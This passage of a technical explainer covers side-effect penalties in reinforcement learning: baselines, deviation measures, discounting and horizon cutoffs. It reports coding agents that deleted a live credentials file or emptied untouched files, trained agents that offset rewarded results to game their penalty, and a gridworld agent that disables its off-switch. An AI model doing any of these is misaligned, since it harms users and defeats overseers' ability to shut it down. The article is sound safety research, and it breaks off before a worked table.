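# Time horizons and discounting in side-effect penalties

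## What a side-effect penalty is and where time enters it

A side-effect penalty, also called an impact penalty or impact regulariser, is a term in an artificial agent's objective that lowers the agent's score when it changes the world in ways its task does not require. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The designer of that reward can usually specify the task but cannot list everything the agent should leave unchanged. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room should also avoid breaking a vase in its path. The penalty substitutes for the missing list by discouraging change in general.

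The software agents of 2026, which run commands on a user's own computer, can easily cause side effects of this kind. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four such products a casual request to tidy a folder. An old settings file among the junk held the only copy of a live system's credentials, and three of the four products deleted it. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to merge one file into another without ever merging the same text twice. It emptied the second file, which nobody had asked it to touch. On 150 tasks of this sort, leading agents did what the user wanted 95.1% of the time but finished without causing the harm under test only 37.0% of the time. The 37.0% figure does not estimate everyday rates, because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which an earlier, weaker agent had already done the harm. Their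 test also inspects the files at the moment the agent stops, so damage that surfaced a month later would not change the score.

### Reward minus a penalty

The usual model cuts time into steps. At each step the agent observes the state of the world, picks an action and receives a reward, and the action helps to determine the next state. One of the available actions is to do nothing. The agent looks for the way of acting that brings the largest total over the whole run, so it may accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. A side-effect penalty changes the number that the agent collects at each step from the plain task reward to

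$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, b_{t+1})$$

Here r is the task reward for taking action a in state s. The baseline b is the state of the world to which the actual state is compared. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the two into a number, and the penalty weight λ sets how much that number counts against the task reward. Some papers write β or μ for λ.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed an early side-effect penalty whose baseline is a world where nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, pointed out that the baseline and the deviation measure are separate choices, and that each can go wrong in its own ways. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reviewed later proposals in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers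 to Avoid Negative Side Effects* and found that most also combine a baseline with a deviation measure. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this form, defining the value of an action as its outcome minus β times the rate of harm relative to a reference action.

The term d doesn't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones, so the weight λ has to do that. Krakovna and colleagues contrast a robot that can reach its goal by walking through a vase with one that has to make an omelette. Walking around the vase takes only a moment longer, so even a modest penalty is enough to make the robot do it. The omelette is worth a lot and can't be made without breaking eggs, so the same penalty doesn't stop the robot from breaking them. This requires a sensible λ, which can be hard to find. If λ is too high, the agent does nothing, and if it is too low, the penalty has little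 effect on what the agent does. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent becomes useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction can take the agent directly from doing nothing to causing damage. Armstrong and Levinstein would also cap the task reward, so that no gain on the task could outweigh an enormous side effect.

### Three baselines and a vase

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. It works well if only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld, a toy environment made of squares, in which this baseline fails. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. Once the customer has eaten it, the starting state cannot be restored, so an agent penalized for departures from that state has a reason to take the dish off the belt.

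The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. It removes that reason, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too. But it can give the agent a reason to undo what it was rewarded for doing. In a second gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off, and the run lasts 20 steps. Suppose for simplicity that the vase would have broken at step 5, that λ is 1, and that the deviation is 1 on every step when the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other. An agent that rescues the vase and leaves it alone is penalized 1 on each of the sixteen steps from 5 to 20, and ends with 34. An agent that rescues the vase, collects the 50 and then puts it back, so that it breaks at step 8, is penalized only on steps 5, 6 and 7, and ends with 47.

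This is offsetting, which means undoing a wanted result of the task so that the world matches the baseline again. Krakovna and colleagues saw trained agents do this under the inaction baseline in five of the eight versions of the penalty they tried. Lindner and colleagues trace it to how people write rewards. The designer rewards the event that marks the task as complete (the vase is off the belt) but leaves out the consequence that made the task worth doing (the vase is still whole next week). The penalty then applies to that consequence because it is absent from the baseline world.

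*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) eliminated offsetting by changing the point at which the two worlds diverge. Its stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase. At the next step, the vase is already off the belt whether the agent acts or not, so leaving it there adds no penalty, while putting it back would count as a new change. All eight versions of the penalty behaved well in the vase world with this baseline. Later work, such as *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), has adopted it for much the same reasons.

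Some offsetting is desirable, though. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, imagine an agent that must open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the hall. The agent should close the door, which undoes its own earlier action. The stepwise baseline gives it no incentive to do so, because once the door is open, the vase would also break if the agent did nothing. Lindner and colleagues distinguish changes that were only a means to the task, such as the open door, from changes that were its purpose, such as the rescued vase. No baseline in their review separates the two. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that undoing something a few steps later is mostly harmless, whereas undoing it years later can hurt people who have since made plans around the change.

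The stepwise baseline has a second weakness, which makes time a problem for the whole method. It misses delayed effects, which appear some steps after the action that causes them. Suppose the agent puts an intact vase on the belt. One step later, the vase is whole in both the actual world and the baseline. When it breaks some steps after that, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the agent is never penalized for the breakage. The standard fix is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state on. The designer compares a rollout from the actual state with one from the baseline, and must choose how far ahead to run them.

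Both inaction baselines also have a problem when doing nothing is harmful. A cleaning robot can safely do nothing, but a car on a winding road would crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that spilling coffee over the seats would not count as a side effect if the baseline is a crash.

### Two ways to measure the deviation

An obvious measure of deviation is how hard it has become to get back to the baseline state. Its defect is that it tops out. After one irreversible change the baseline is out of reach, and the agent pays the maximum whether it has broken one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues put in its place, looks at every state instead of one:

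$$d_{RR}(s; b) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(b; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

S is the set of all states, and R(s; x) is the reachability of state x from state s. When outcomes are certain, R equals $\gamma_r^n$, where n is the number of steps on the quickest route and $\gamma_r$ is at most 1. With $\gamma_r$ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and an unreachable state has a reachability of 0. The formula averages the drop in reachability from the baseline over all states and ignores gains. Breaking a hundred vases makes far more states unreachable than breaking one, so the penalty is larger.

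Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue them:

$$d_{AUP}(s, a) = \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s, \varnothing)}$$

$Q_i(s, a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The vertical bars take the absolute value, so the penalty counts gains in ability as much as losses. An agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue nearly every goal, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalize this. Turner and colleagues drew thirty random goals by default and found that five were enough.

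Both formulas count options and have no term for harm. Using them to limit harm relies on the hope that destroying something people value usually destroys options as well.

### Discounting and the effective horizon

Both measures and the agent's overall objective contain a discount. A discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies an effect's weight for each step of delay, so an effect n steps away has weight $\gamma^n$. Its original purpose was mainly technical. Leike (2016) explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that an endless sum of rewards may have no finite value, and that discounting avoids this problem. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues use another interpretation, in which γ is the probability, at each step, that the run continues.

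The effective horizon is the delay beyond which discounted effects hardly count. A common rule of thumb puts it at 1/(1−γ) steps, which gives 20 steps for γ = 0.95, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 250 for γ = 0.996. However, at γ = 0.99 the first 100 steps hold only about 63% of the total weight. Leike gives a stricter definition, in which the horizon is the logarithm of ε to the base γ, rounded up, where ε is the share of the weight one is willing to neglect. With ε = 5%, the horizon covers 95% of the weight and is about 58 steps at γ = 0.95, 298 at γ = 0.99 and 747 at γ = 0.996. A small change in the third decimal place of γ can therefore move the horizon by hundreds of steps.

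Leike's framework also covers a horizon cutoff, which is a discount function that stays constant up to some step m and is zero from then on, so later effects get no weight.

### Four settings that people confuse

Papers on side effects tend to use the same symbol, γ, for every discount, which hides the four separate decisions a designer has to make about time.

One place time enters is the discount on the stream of penalties. The agent adds up reward minus penalty over the run, and a discount factor multiplies each step's total by γ for every step of delay. A penalty at step 200 is therefore discounted as much as a reward at step 200. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* does this explicitly, with a single discounted sum over outcomes and harms. Most designers choose γ for the task rather than with side effects in mind, and the same value then applies to the penalty.

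The discount inside the deviation measure has a different purpose. In relative reachability, this discount, $\gamma_r$, determines whether a delay in reaching a state counts as a loss. Suppose the agent blocks a corridor but leaves a detour open. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, the penalty is zero because every state can still be reached eventually, but if $\gamma_r$ is below 1, the longer route is penalised. Neither value accounts for when the damage occurs. Krakovna and colleagues use separate symbols for $\gamma_r$ and $\gamma$, and test $\gamma_r$ at 0.99 and 1. In the AUP experiments of Turner and colleagues, a single factor, 0.996 by default, is used for both the auxiliary goals and the penalised reward.

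Time also enters through the length and weighting of the inaction rollout. Turner and colleagues' planning agents simulate inaction up to step 9 of a run and compare the two worlds at that step. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every delay $k$, with weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$, so their rollout has no end, but later comparisons count for less. Naiff and Goel treat the rollout's length as a problem in its own right, because a rollout too short for a given effect misses it completely.

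The last decision is when the baseline branches off from what the agent actually did. The inaction baseline branches off at the start of the run, and the stepwise baseline at the latest action. This choice determines when the agent is penalized. Under the inaction baseline, the agent is penalized when the vase breaks and for as long as it stays broken, while under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized only when it acts, if at all.

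These settings are easy to confuse because two of them can discount a delayed effect by the same amount in different ways. Suppose an action permanently breaks a vase k steps later, the run never ends, and a broken vase counts as a deviation of 1. With the inaction baseline and no rollout, the agent receives a penalty of λ at every step from k onwards, and discounting the stream reduces the total to $\lambda\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. With the stepwise baseline and a fading rollout, the agent receives a penalty of $\lambda\gamma^k$ immediately. The factor $\gamma^k$ appears in both totals, but in the second it comes from the rollout, so removing the discount from the stream alone would not remove it. The totals also differ by a factor of 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, so a λ that suits one design will be badly wrong for the other. Comparing the rollouts at a single date instead gives a penalty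 of the full λ if the vase has broken by then and zero otherwise.

### The buried drum

The paper *General Discounting versus Average Reward* remarks that for every effective horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Similarly, however long the horizon, one can describe a harmful side effect that lies beyond it.

An agent has to clean a machine and can do it in two ways. Route A uses a hot wash that runs off and immediately kills a strip of grass, a harm of 1. Route B uses a solvent, which the agent seals in a steel drum and buries. At step 200, the drum leaks with probability 0.5 and does a harm of 100. If it does not leak then, it never will. Both routes finish the task at the same time for the same reward, so the agent's choice depends only on the penalty. In this example, λ is 1, the harms are in the units of the deviation measure, and each harm counts once, on the step when it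 happens. If the agent had done nothing, there would be no dead grass and no drum.

If we ignore when the harms occur, the expected harm is 0.5 × 100 = 50 for route B and 1 for route A, so route A is clearly better. Now let w be the penalty's weight on an effect 200 steps away. The penalty is 50w for route B and still 1 for route A, so the agent takes route B and buries the drum whenever w is below 0.02.

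A weight that low needs a reason. The chance that the drum holds can't be the reason, because the probability of 0.5 has already halved the harm. One possible reason is pure time preference, giving an effect less weight only because it comes later. Another is distrust of the forecast, because 0.5 is a prediction made 200 steps ahead and the true chance of a leak could be much higher or lower. What weight should the penalty give to step 200, and for which of these reasons?

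## The case for discounting later side effects

Side-effect penalties most commonly weight an effect n steps away by $\gamma^n$, with the same γ the agent uses for its task. A designer can adopt this discount by default, since it comes with the learning algorithm. There are also good arguments for it, which differ in how small a γ they can justify.

### Finite totals and learning that settles

Penalties, like rewards, need finite totals. Suppose an agent receives a penalty of λ at every step for one broken vase. In a run that never ends, its total penalty is infinite without a discount. The total for a hundred broken vases is also infinite, so the agent has no reason to prefer the smaller damage. At γ = 0.99, the total for one vase is 100λ. If a hundred vases count as a hundred times the deviation, their total is 10,000λ, so the agent can distinguish the two outcomes.

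The learning algorithm needs the discount too. Turner and colleagues used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the total future reward for each action in each state. After every step, the agent moves one estimate towards the reward it has just received plus γ times its best estimate for the next state, so any error in that second estimate is multiplied by γ. In the simplest case, where the agent has an exact model and revises all its estimates at once, each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its former size. Reducing the error to a thousandth of its original size then takes at most 135 rounds at γ = 0.95, 688 at 0.99 and 1,724 at 0.996, but this guarantee no longer holds at γ = 1.

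Turner and colleagues' proof that AUP agents eventually learn stable values assumes a γ below 1. Krakovna and colleagues left an undiscounted version of the attainable-utility measure out of their experiments because it had trouble converging. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) note in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that the variance of the updates grows sharply as γ approaches 1, which makes training slow and unstable.

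These arguments show that training takes longer when the discount factor γ is high, but they don't establish how far below 1 it should be. At γ = 0.99999, all totals are finite, and a leak at step 200 keeps 99.8% of its weight. A run of fixed length, like the 20 steps of the vase world, has a finite total even without discounting.

### A constant chance that the process ends

A discount can also stand for a real probability. Suppose that at each step the process has the same chance h of ending, whatever has happened so far, and that nothing matters once it has ended. The chance of getting through one step is 1−h, and the chance of getting through t steps is $(1-h)^t$. If $d_t$ is the deviation at step t and T is the random step at which the process ends, the expected total is

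$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t<T} d_t\Big] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (1-h)^t\, d_t = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t d_t \quad\text{with}\quad \gamma = 1-h$$

An agent that adds up undiscounted penalties but has a fixed chance of stopping at each step ranks all plans exactly as an agent that discounts and never stops. For example, a γ of 0.99 corresponds to a 1% chance of stopping at each step and an average run of 100 steps. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) gives the same derivation in continuous time, where the hazard rate h is the rate at which the logarithm of the survival probability falls. If h is constant, the probability of surviving to time t is $e^{-ht}$, so γ is $e^{-h}$.

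This argument is attractive because it relies only on the chance that a later harm never happens, and doesn't require treating a harm as less bad because it comes later. But it assumes that the hazard is known and constant, which Fedus and colleagues call a strong assumption. If the designer is unsure of the hazard, the appropriate discount rate falls over time, which gives distant effects more weight than a constant rate would.

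For side effects, though, the more doubtful assumption is that nothing matters after the end. Krakovna and colleagues use this reading of γ in their work on future tasks. They suppose that when the current task ends, an unknown new one begins in the environment as the agent left it. The agent gets an extra reward for how well it could do the new task, so breaking a vase reduces this reward because the new task may require one. They make the extra reward as large as they can while still letting the agent finish its current task. In this model, the damage starts to matter when the current task ends. The chance that somebody switches the robot off is a reason to discount the rewards it would have gone on to earn, but not the damage that outlasts it.

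For the drum, γ = 0.99 would be right if there were a 1% chance at each step that a later leak would stop mattering, perhaps because somebody digs the drum up. A leak at step 200 would then have a 13% chance of still mattering. The 1% figure is a claim about the site that people could check. They would also have to check that the 0.5 probability of a leak doesn't already allow for somebody removing the drum. Otherwise, the discount would count that possibility twice.

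### A short horizon as protection against a bad model

The argument with the most experimental support is about agents whose model of the world is inaccurate. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) separate two discount factors that usually share a symbol. The evaluation factor, $\gamma_{eval}$, defines how good a policy really is, and the designer can't change it. The planning factor, γ, is the one the agent uses to plan. If the model is perfect, the only possible benefit of setting γ below $\gamma_{eval}$ is less computation. But if the model is estimated from limited data, a lower γ can produce better decisions, even when they are evaluated with $\gamma_{eval}$.

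The explanation is overfitting, the tendency of a flexible method to fit accidents in its data. Call a rule that assigns an action to every state a policy. Jiang and colleagues fix the rewards, let the rest of the environment vary, and count the policies that could turn out to be optimal. At γ = 0 there is only one, which always takes the largest immediate reward (assuming no ties). The set grows with γ. With 10 states and 2 actions, it reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies as γ approaches 1. The more candidates there are, the likelier it is that one of them looks best because of noise. This leads to a bound on the loss from planning with γ in the estimated model, which holds with probability at least 1−δ:

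$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma_{eval}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{eval})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{max} + \frac{2R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

Here $R_{max}$ is the largest possible reward, n is the number of observations of each action in each state, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of candidate policies. The left term bounds the loss from planning over too short a horizon, and it vanishes when γ equals $\gamma_{eval}$. The right term bounds the loss from errors in the learned model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The bound is therefore usually lowest at some intermediate γ, which rises as data accumulate.

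Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random environments of 10 states and 2 actions, with $\gamma_{eval}$ at 0.99. For each environment they generated 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 runs of 10 steps. They built a model from each dataset and planned in it using eleven values of γ. The best γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of two or three steps, and it rose with the amount of data. They also tested an agent that had an accurate simulator but too little time to use it fully. In a benchmark about collecting rock samples, the agent planned by sampling 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated runs. An intermediate planning depth scored best at each sample size, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

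Later work supports this finding but limits when it applies. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that for several learning methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding an explicit regularization term, the standard remedy for overfitting. How well a lower γ works depends on the size and distribution of the data and on the mixing rate, which is how quickly the starting state stops affecting the process. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to agents that learn from a fixed dataset. A lower γ is better when the dataset is small or has gaps, and it has the same effect as pessimism about the model.

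Noise in the agent's sensors can have a similar effect. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, trained 150 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five values of γ from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of noise. Without noise, the agents with the longest horizon did best. With moderate noise, a shorter horizon could work better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task.

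The effect also appears in current systems that plan inside a learned model. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four control tasks. At 20 steps, returns on three of the four were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the system's standard 6 steps. The horizon can also vary by state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how large its model's errors are around each state and sets its horizon accordingly, which made learning more efficient.

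It is unclear how much of this carries over to side effects. These experiments measure task reward, which in most of them arrives throughout the run, so an agent that misjudges one step can often recover at the next. In the random environments of Jiang and colleagues, every action leads to one of five states out of ten, so the consequences of any single choice soon fade. The shortsightedness term matters most for lasting effects, such as a buried drum. With $\gamma_{eval}$ at 0.99 and γ at 0.65, the term comes to 97 times the largest reward, while the most any policy could collect is 100 times that reward. The good average results don't rule out a very bad result in an environment where the important event comes late.

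Discounting is also a crude way to express distrust of a forecast. Suppose the forecast about the drum has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, which leaves a 13% chance that it is still right at step 200. Giving the leak a weight of 0.13 then means assuming that there is no leak if the forecast is wrong. If the drum would still leak with probability 0.3 in that case, the expected harm is 0.134 × 50 + 0.866 × 30, or about 33, rather than the discounted figure of 6.7.

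### What happened in side-effect experiments

Two of the studies that introduced the main deviation measures also varied the discount. Turner and colleagues did so for AUP in small gridworlds. Their agents learned without a model over 6,000 runs of at most 20 steps each, exploring at random for the first 4,000 and then mostly taking the action they rated best. λ was 0.67 by default. The performance measure gave an agent 1 point for finishing the task and subtracted 2 for causing the side effect.

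Low values of γ led to large penalties for merely moving about. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives reward at one particular square. Each step towards or away from that square changes the goal's discounted value by a factor of γ, or about half at γ = 0.5 but only 0.4% at 0.996. In the Options world, where the agent has to get past a crate without wedging it in a corner, the best value was about 0.996. Performance declined as γ got closer to 1 because the agent needed more experience to learn the values of the auxiliary goals.

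This result supports discounting less than it seems to. A γ below 1 helped, but for the practical reason that 6,000 runs were too few to learn with a higher γ. The best setting in the sweep, 0.996, hardly discounted anything within a run, since an effect at the end of a 20-step run still had 92% of its weight. The sweep provides no evidence about harms at step 200, because no run lasted that long.

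Krakovna and colleagues varied $\gamma_r$, the discount in the deviation measure, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds (independent repetitions of the training). Each agent trained for 10,000 runs. For every version of the penalty, they tried eight values of its weight λ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best one, so that no version failed just because λ was poorly chosen.

The discount made little difference on the sushi belt, but it mattered a good deal in the vase world under the inaction baseline. Four of the five discounted versions rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt, and the fifth did so some of the time. Only one of the three undiscounted versions put it back, and that one also penalizes gains in reachability.

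The reason is that a discounted measure penalizes reversible changes. Once the vase has broken in the baseline world, every state with a broken vase is quickly reachable there. In the actual world, the agent would first have to return the vase to the belt and wait for it to fall. If that takes 5 steps, the reachability of those states is $0.99^5$, about 0.95, and the agent is penalized for the 0.05 difference at every step until it puts the vase back. With $\gamma_r$ at 1, the delay adds no penalty, so the agent has nothing to offset.

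The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting even with a discounted measure, so the problem comes from combining a discounted measure with the inaction baseline. Removing the discount also has a drawback, because an undiscounted measure that counts only losses ignores every reversible change, including some that people would mind, such as a robot moving all the furniture into one room. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a penalty meant to cover reversible changes should use the stepwise baseline.

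### The drum under a discount

With a discount, the penalty for route B is $50\gamma^{200}$, while route A costs 1 whatever γ is.

| γ | Chance of ending per step | Weight at step 200 | Penalty for route B | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.00004 | 0.002 | B, bury the drum |
| 0.98 | 2% | 0.018 | 0.88 | B, bury the drum |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.13 | 6.7 | A, hot wash |
| 0.996 | 0.4% | 0.45 | 22.4 | A, hot wash |

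The agent buries the drum when γ is below about 0.981 and takes the route with less expected harm when γ is above it. So discounting doesn't always lead the agent to bury the drum, but 0.98 and 0.99 are both ordinary settings, and a designer might choose between them by which one trains faster. The agent's choice is just as sensitive to when the drum would leak. At γ = 0.99 it buries any drum that would leak more than 389 steps later, and at 0.996 any drum that would leak more than 976 steps later.

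### How fast the required penalty grows

The main objection to discounting is that the penalty weight needed to deter a harm grows exponentially with the delay. Suppose an action gives the agent a reward of 1 now and causes a deviation of 1 after k steps. With discount factor γ and penalty weight λ, the agent avoids the action only if $\lambda\gamma^k > 1$, so λ must exceed $1/\gamma^k$. At γ = 0.99, this threshold is about 7.5 for a delay of 200 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps. At γ = 0.95, it is about 28,500 for 200 steps.

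Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a general version in *Safe Value Functions*. For an agent that must never enter certain failure states, they show that some finite penalty on failure is enough to make the best plan under that penalty safe, provided there is a limit $T_f$ on how long the agent can put off a failure that has become unavoidable. But the penalty in their theorem contains the factor $1/\gamma^{T_f}$, and they warn that the penalty can be extremely large if the agent is shortsighted.

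They illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. If it drives over the edge, it falls for a time $T_f$ and breaks on the ground. The designer has chosen the rewards badly, so the robot loses 1 per unit of time on most of the shelf and gains 1 per unit of time while falling. With a horizon of one time unit, and the shelf length and speed from their plots, their formula gives a minimum penalty of 4.4 for a fall of 1 unit. The minimum rises to 295 for a fall of 5 units and about 43,900 for 10 units. A longer horizon lowers the minimum only up to a point. For the 1-unit fall, it drops from 59 at a horizon of 0.2 to 4.4 at a horizon of 1, then rises to 5.9 at a horizon of 100, because a farsighted robot also counts the future losses from staying on the shelf.

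Massiani and colleagues therefore advise designers to penalize the earlier state when one bad state leads to another. In the drum example, the designer would penalize the agent when it buries the solvent instead of when the solvent leaks. This is good advice for known hazards, but side-effect penalties are meant for hazards that nobody has listed beforehand.

### Raising the penalty weight

One could keep the discount and raise λ until distant harms count enough, but *Safe Value Functions* seems to support this only under certain conditions. Massiani and colleagues prove that, above a minimum size, a larger penalty never makes the best plan worse, because the agent avoids failure and never incurs the penalty. Their result assumes that the penalty applies only to failure states and that the agent can avoid those states with certainty. Where it can't, they expect a penalty on failure to make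 the agent's behaviour worse. They also caution that in practice a very large penalty can hamper exploration and make the problem numerically hard to solve.

An impact penalty applies to every change, so a higher λ increases the penalty for near effects by the same factor as for distant ones. At γ = 0.99, deterring a harm 200 steps away takes a λ of 7.5. An immediate side effect of the same size then incurs a penalty of 7.5, and the agent will turn down a task worth 7 rather than cause it. Deterring a harm 1,000 steps away takes a λ of 23,000, which would stop the agent from doing anything with a noticeable side effect, even breaking an egg to make an omelette.

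Raising λ does not help at all in the drum example, because both routes have side effects. At γ = 0.95 and λ = 1, the penalty is 1 for route A and about 0.002 for route B. At λ = 1,000, the penalties are 1,000 and about 1.75. The agent buries the drum at both weights, and the higher weight only widens the gap between the penalties. Raising λ would help if the agent were neglecting a clean but slower route for the sake of reward.

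The AUP experiments show how easily a side-effect penalty can outweigh the reward for completing a task. Reaching the goal ends the run, after which the agent can no longer pursue any of its auxiliary goals. The scaled penalty for that step is exactly λ and the reward is 1, so the agent nets 1−λ. Turner and colleagues found that the agent never reached the goal when λ was above 1.

One of their gridworlds tests a delayed effect. The agent will shut down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. At γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now has a value of 250, and waiting one step has a value of 249, because the agent can still disable the switch afterwards. A single-step comparison therefore shows a change of 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would show 250. Agents that used the single-step comparison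 left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, where they would not finish a task anyway, so raising λ was not a useful remedy. Agents with a perfect model and an inaction rollout left it alone at λ = 0.67. The single-step agents failed because they lacked the rollout, not because of the discount.

### Learning over several horizons

If no single γ suits both training and distant harms, an agent might use several. Fedus and colleagues trained networks to estimate values under many discount factors at once, and found that this often improved play on Atari games, even when it was only an auxiliary task. Moghimi and colleagues have since corrected part of the method. When the combined discount isn't exponential, the best action depends on the time step as well as the state, and their agents scored better on Atari when they accounted for this.

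In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) let the agent adjust the mixture itself. They first measured the best fixed horizon for each of three gridworld tasks, which was 16 to 32 steps for gathering scattered items, anywhere from 32 to 512 for reaching a goal past lava, and 128 for a task with a large prize that disappears after a while. They then gave one agent ten discount factors and let it learn how to weight them as the task changed. Its returns stayed close to those of the best fixed factor for each task, although in about half the runs on the last task it favoured factors that did worse on their own.

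They also give an example of delayed harm. One branch of a fork gives a reward of 10 at once. The other gives nothing, then 50, then takes the 50 away, so its discounted value is $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$. An agent with γ between about 0.28 and 0.72 takes the second branch and ends with a total reward of zero. An agent with a lower γ takes the 10 because it discounts the 50 heavily, and one with a higher γ takes it because it gives more weight to the later loss. Lengthening the horizon a little can therefore lead to a worse choice, if the agent gives more weight to an action's benefit but still too little to the harm that follows.

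*Q(γ_H)* (Albelaihi and Altahhan, 2026) ties the mixture to the agent's confidence, meaning how clearly one action looks better than the rest. As its confidence grows, the agent shifts weight from short horizons to long ones. On two tasks where the reward comes late, this agent needed 6.0% and 2.1% fewer steps over all of training than the best rival with a fixed γ. In versions of the same tasks with neural networks, it beat a standard method by 7.0% and 8.5%, though only the 7.0% was statistically significant. Some agents with a fixed γ of 0.99 did better in two gridworlds with a cliff, where a wrong step brings a large penalty. The comparison favored the rivals, because Albelaihi and Altahhan chose each rival's γ after seeing the results.

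None of these agents had a side-effect penalty, and the confidence rule could work badly with one. Albelaihi and Altahhan used five discount factors from 0.70 to 0.99, and only 0.99 gives much weight to an event 200 steps away. In one of their tasks, that factor's share of the mixture ranged from 2.7% to 47.9%, depending on the state. If the drum's penalty went through the same mixture, the agent would lose about 0.2 by taking route B when the share was lowest and 3.2 when it was highest, against 1 by taking route A. It would therefore take route B and bury the drum when it was least sure what to do.

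## The case for a fixed look-ahead in the agent's model

Under discounting, an effect's weight shrinks with delay but never reaches zero, so even the agent's model's predictions for step 10,000 slightly affect the penalty. A horizon cutoff counts effects in full up to some step m and ignores later ones. In a side-effect penalty, m is normally the length of the inaction rollout.

### Why stop at a fixed step

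With a cutoff, the designer knows in advance how much computation the penalty needs. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, the agent can move in four directions or do nothing, so each decision takes five rollouts. That comes to 45 simulated steps if m is 9 and 1,000 if m is 200. A comparison that never ends needs a shortcut. Krakovna and colleagues use a recursion, which follows from the definition of their weighted sum:

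$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)\,V(s) + \gamma\, RV(I(s))$$

V(s) is the value of state s for some goal, I(s) is the state one step later if the agent does nothing, and RV(s) is the weighted average of V over the whole rollout. The paper's implementation works only if doing nothing in s always leads to the same next state. Its version of the off-switch test breaks this assumption, so the paper has no results for the stepwise baseline on that test.

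A cutoff also makes the forecast easier to check. A tester can let the agent act, keep it idle for m steps, and compare the result with the model's prediction. A second run, with the agent idle from the start, tests the baseline forecast. No finite test can cover all of an infinite discounted sum, although at γ = 0.99 a test of 298 steps would cover 95% of its weight. A designer can also publish the number of steps and an auditor can enforce it, like a legal time limit on an environmental assessment.

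The third argument is that the penalty should not depend on predictions the model can't make reliably. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a forecast has a 91% chance of still being right at step 9 but only a 13% chance at step 200. Discounting gives the later forecast a small weight but still includes it in the penalty. Long rollouts can also make the penalty useless. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment, any action soon leads to a world very different from the baseline. Every action then incurs a heavy penalty, and the agent does nothing. If the designer lowers λ so that the agent acts, the penalty may no longer prevent real damage. Ending the rollout before the two worlds diverge would avoid this.

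Another advantage of a cutoff over a discount is that λ doesn't have to grow with the delay inside the window. Any λ above 1 deters an action that earns 1 now and causes a deviation of 1 after k steps if k is at most m, but no λ is large enough if k exceeds m.

### An inaction rollout, step by step

Suppose, as Krakovna and colleagues do, that a vase breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the conveyor belt. To compute the penalty, the agent makes two copies of the world as it was just before the action. It puts the vase on the belt in one copy and does nothing in the other. From then on it does nothing in either copy, and compares them. If only a broken vase counts as a deviation, the comparison looks like this:

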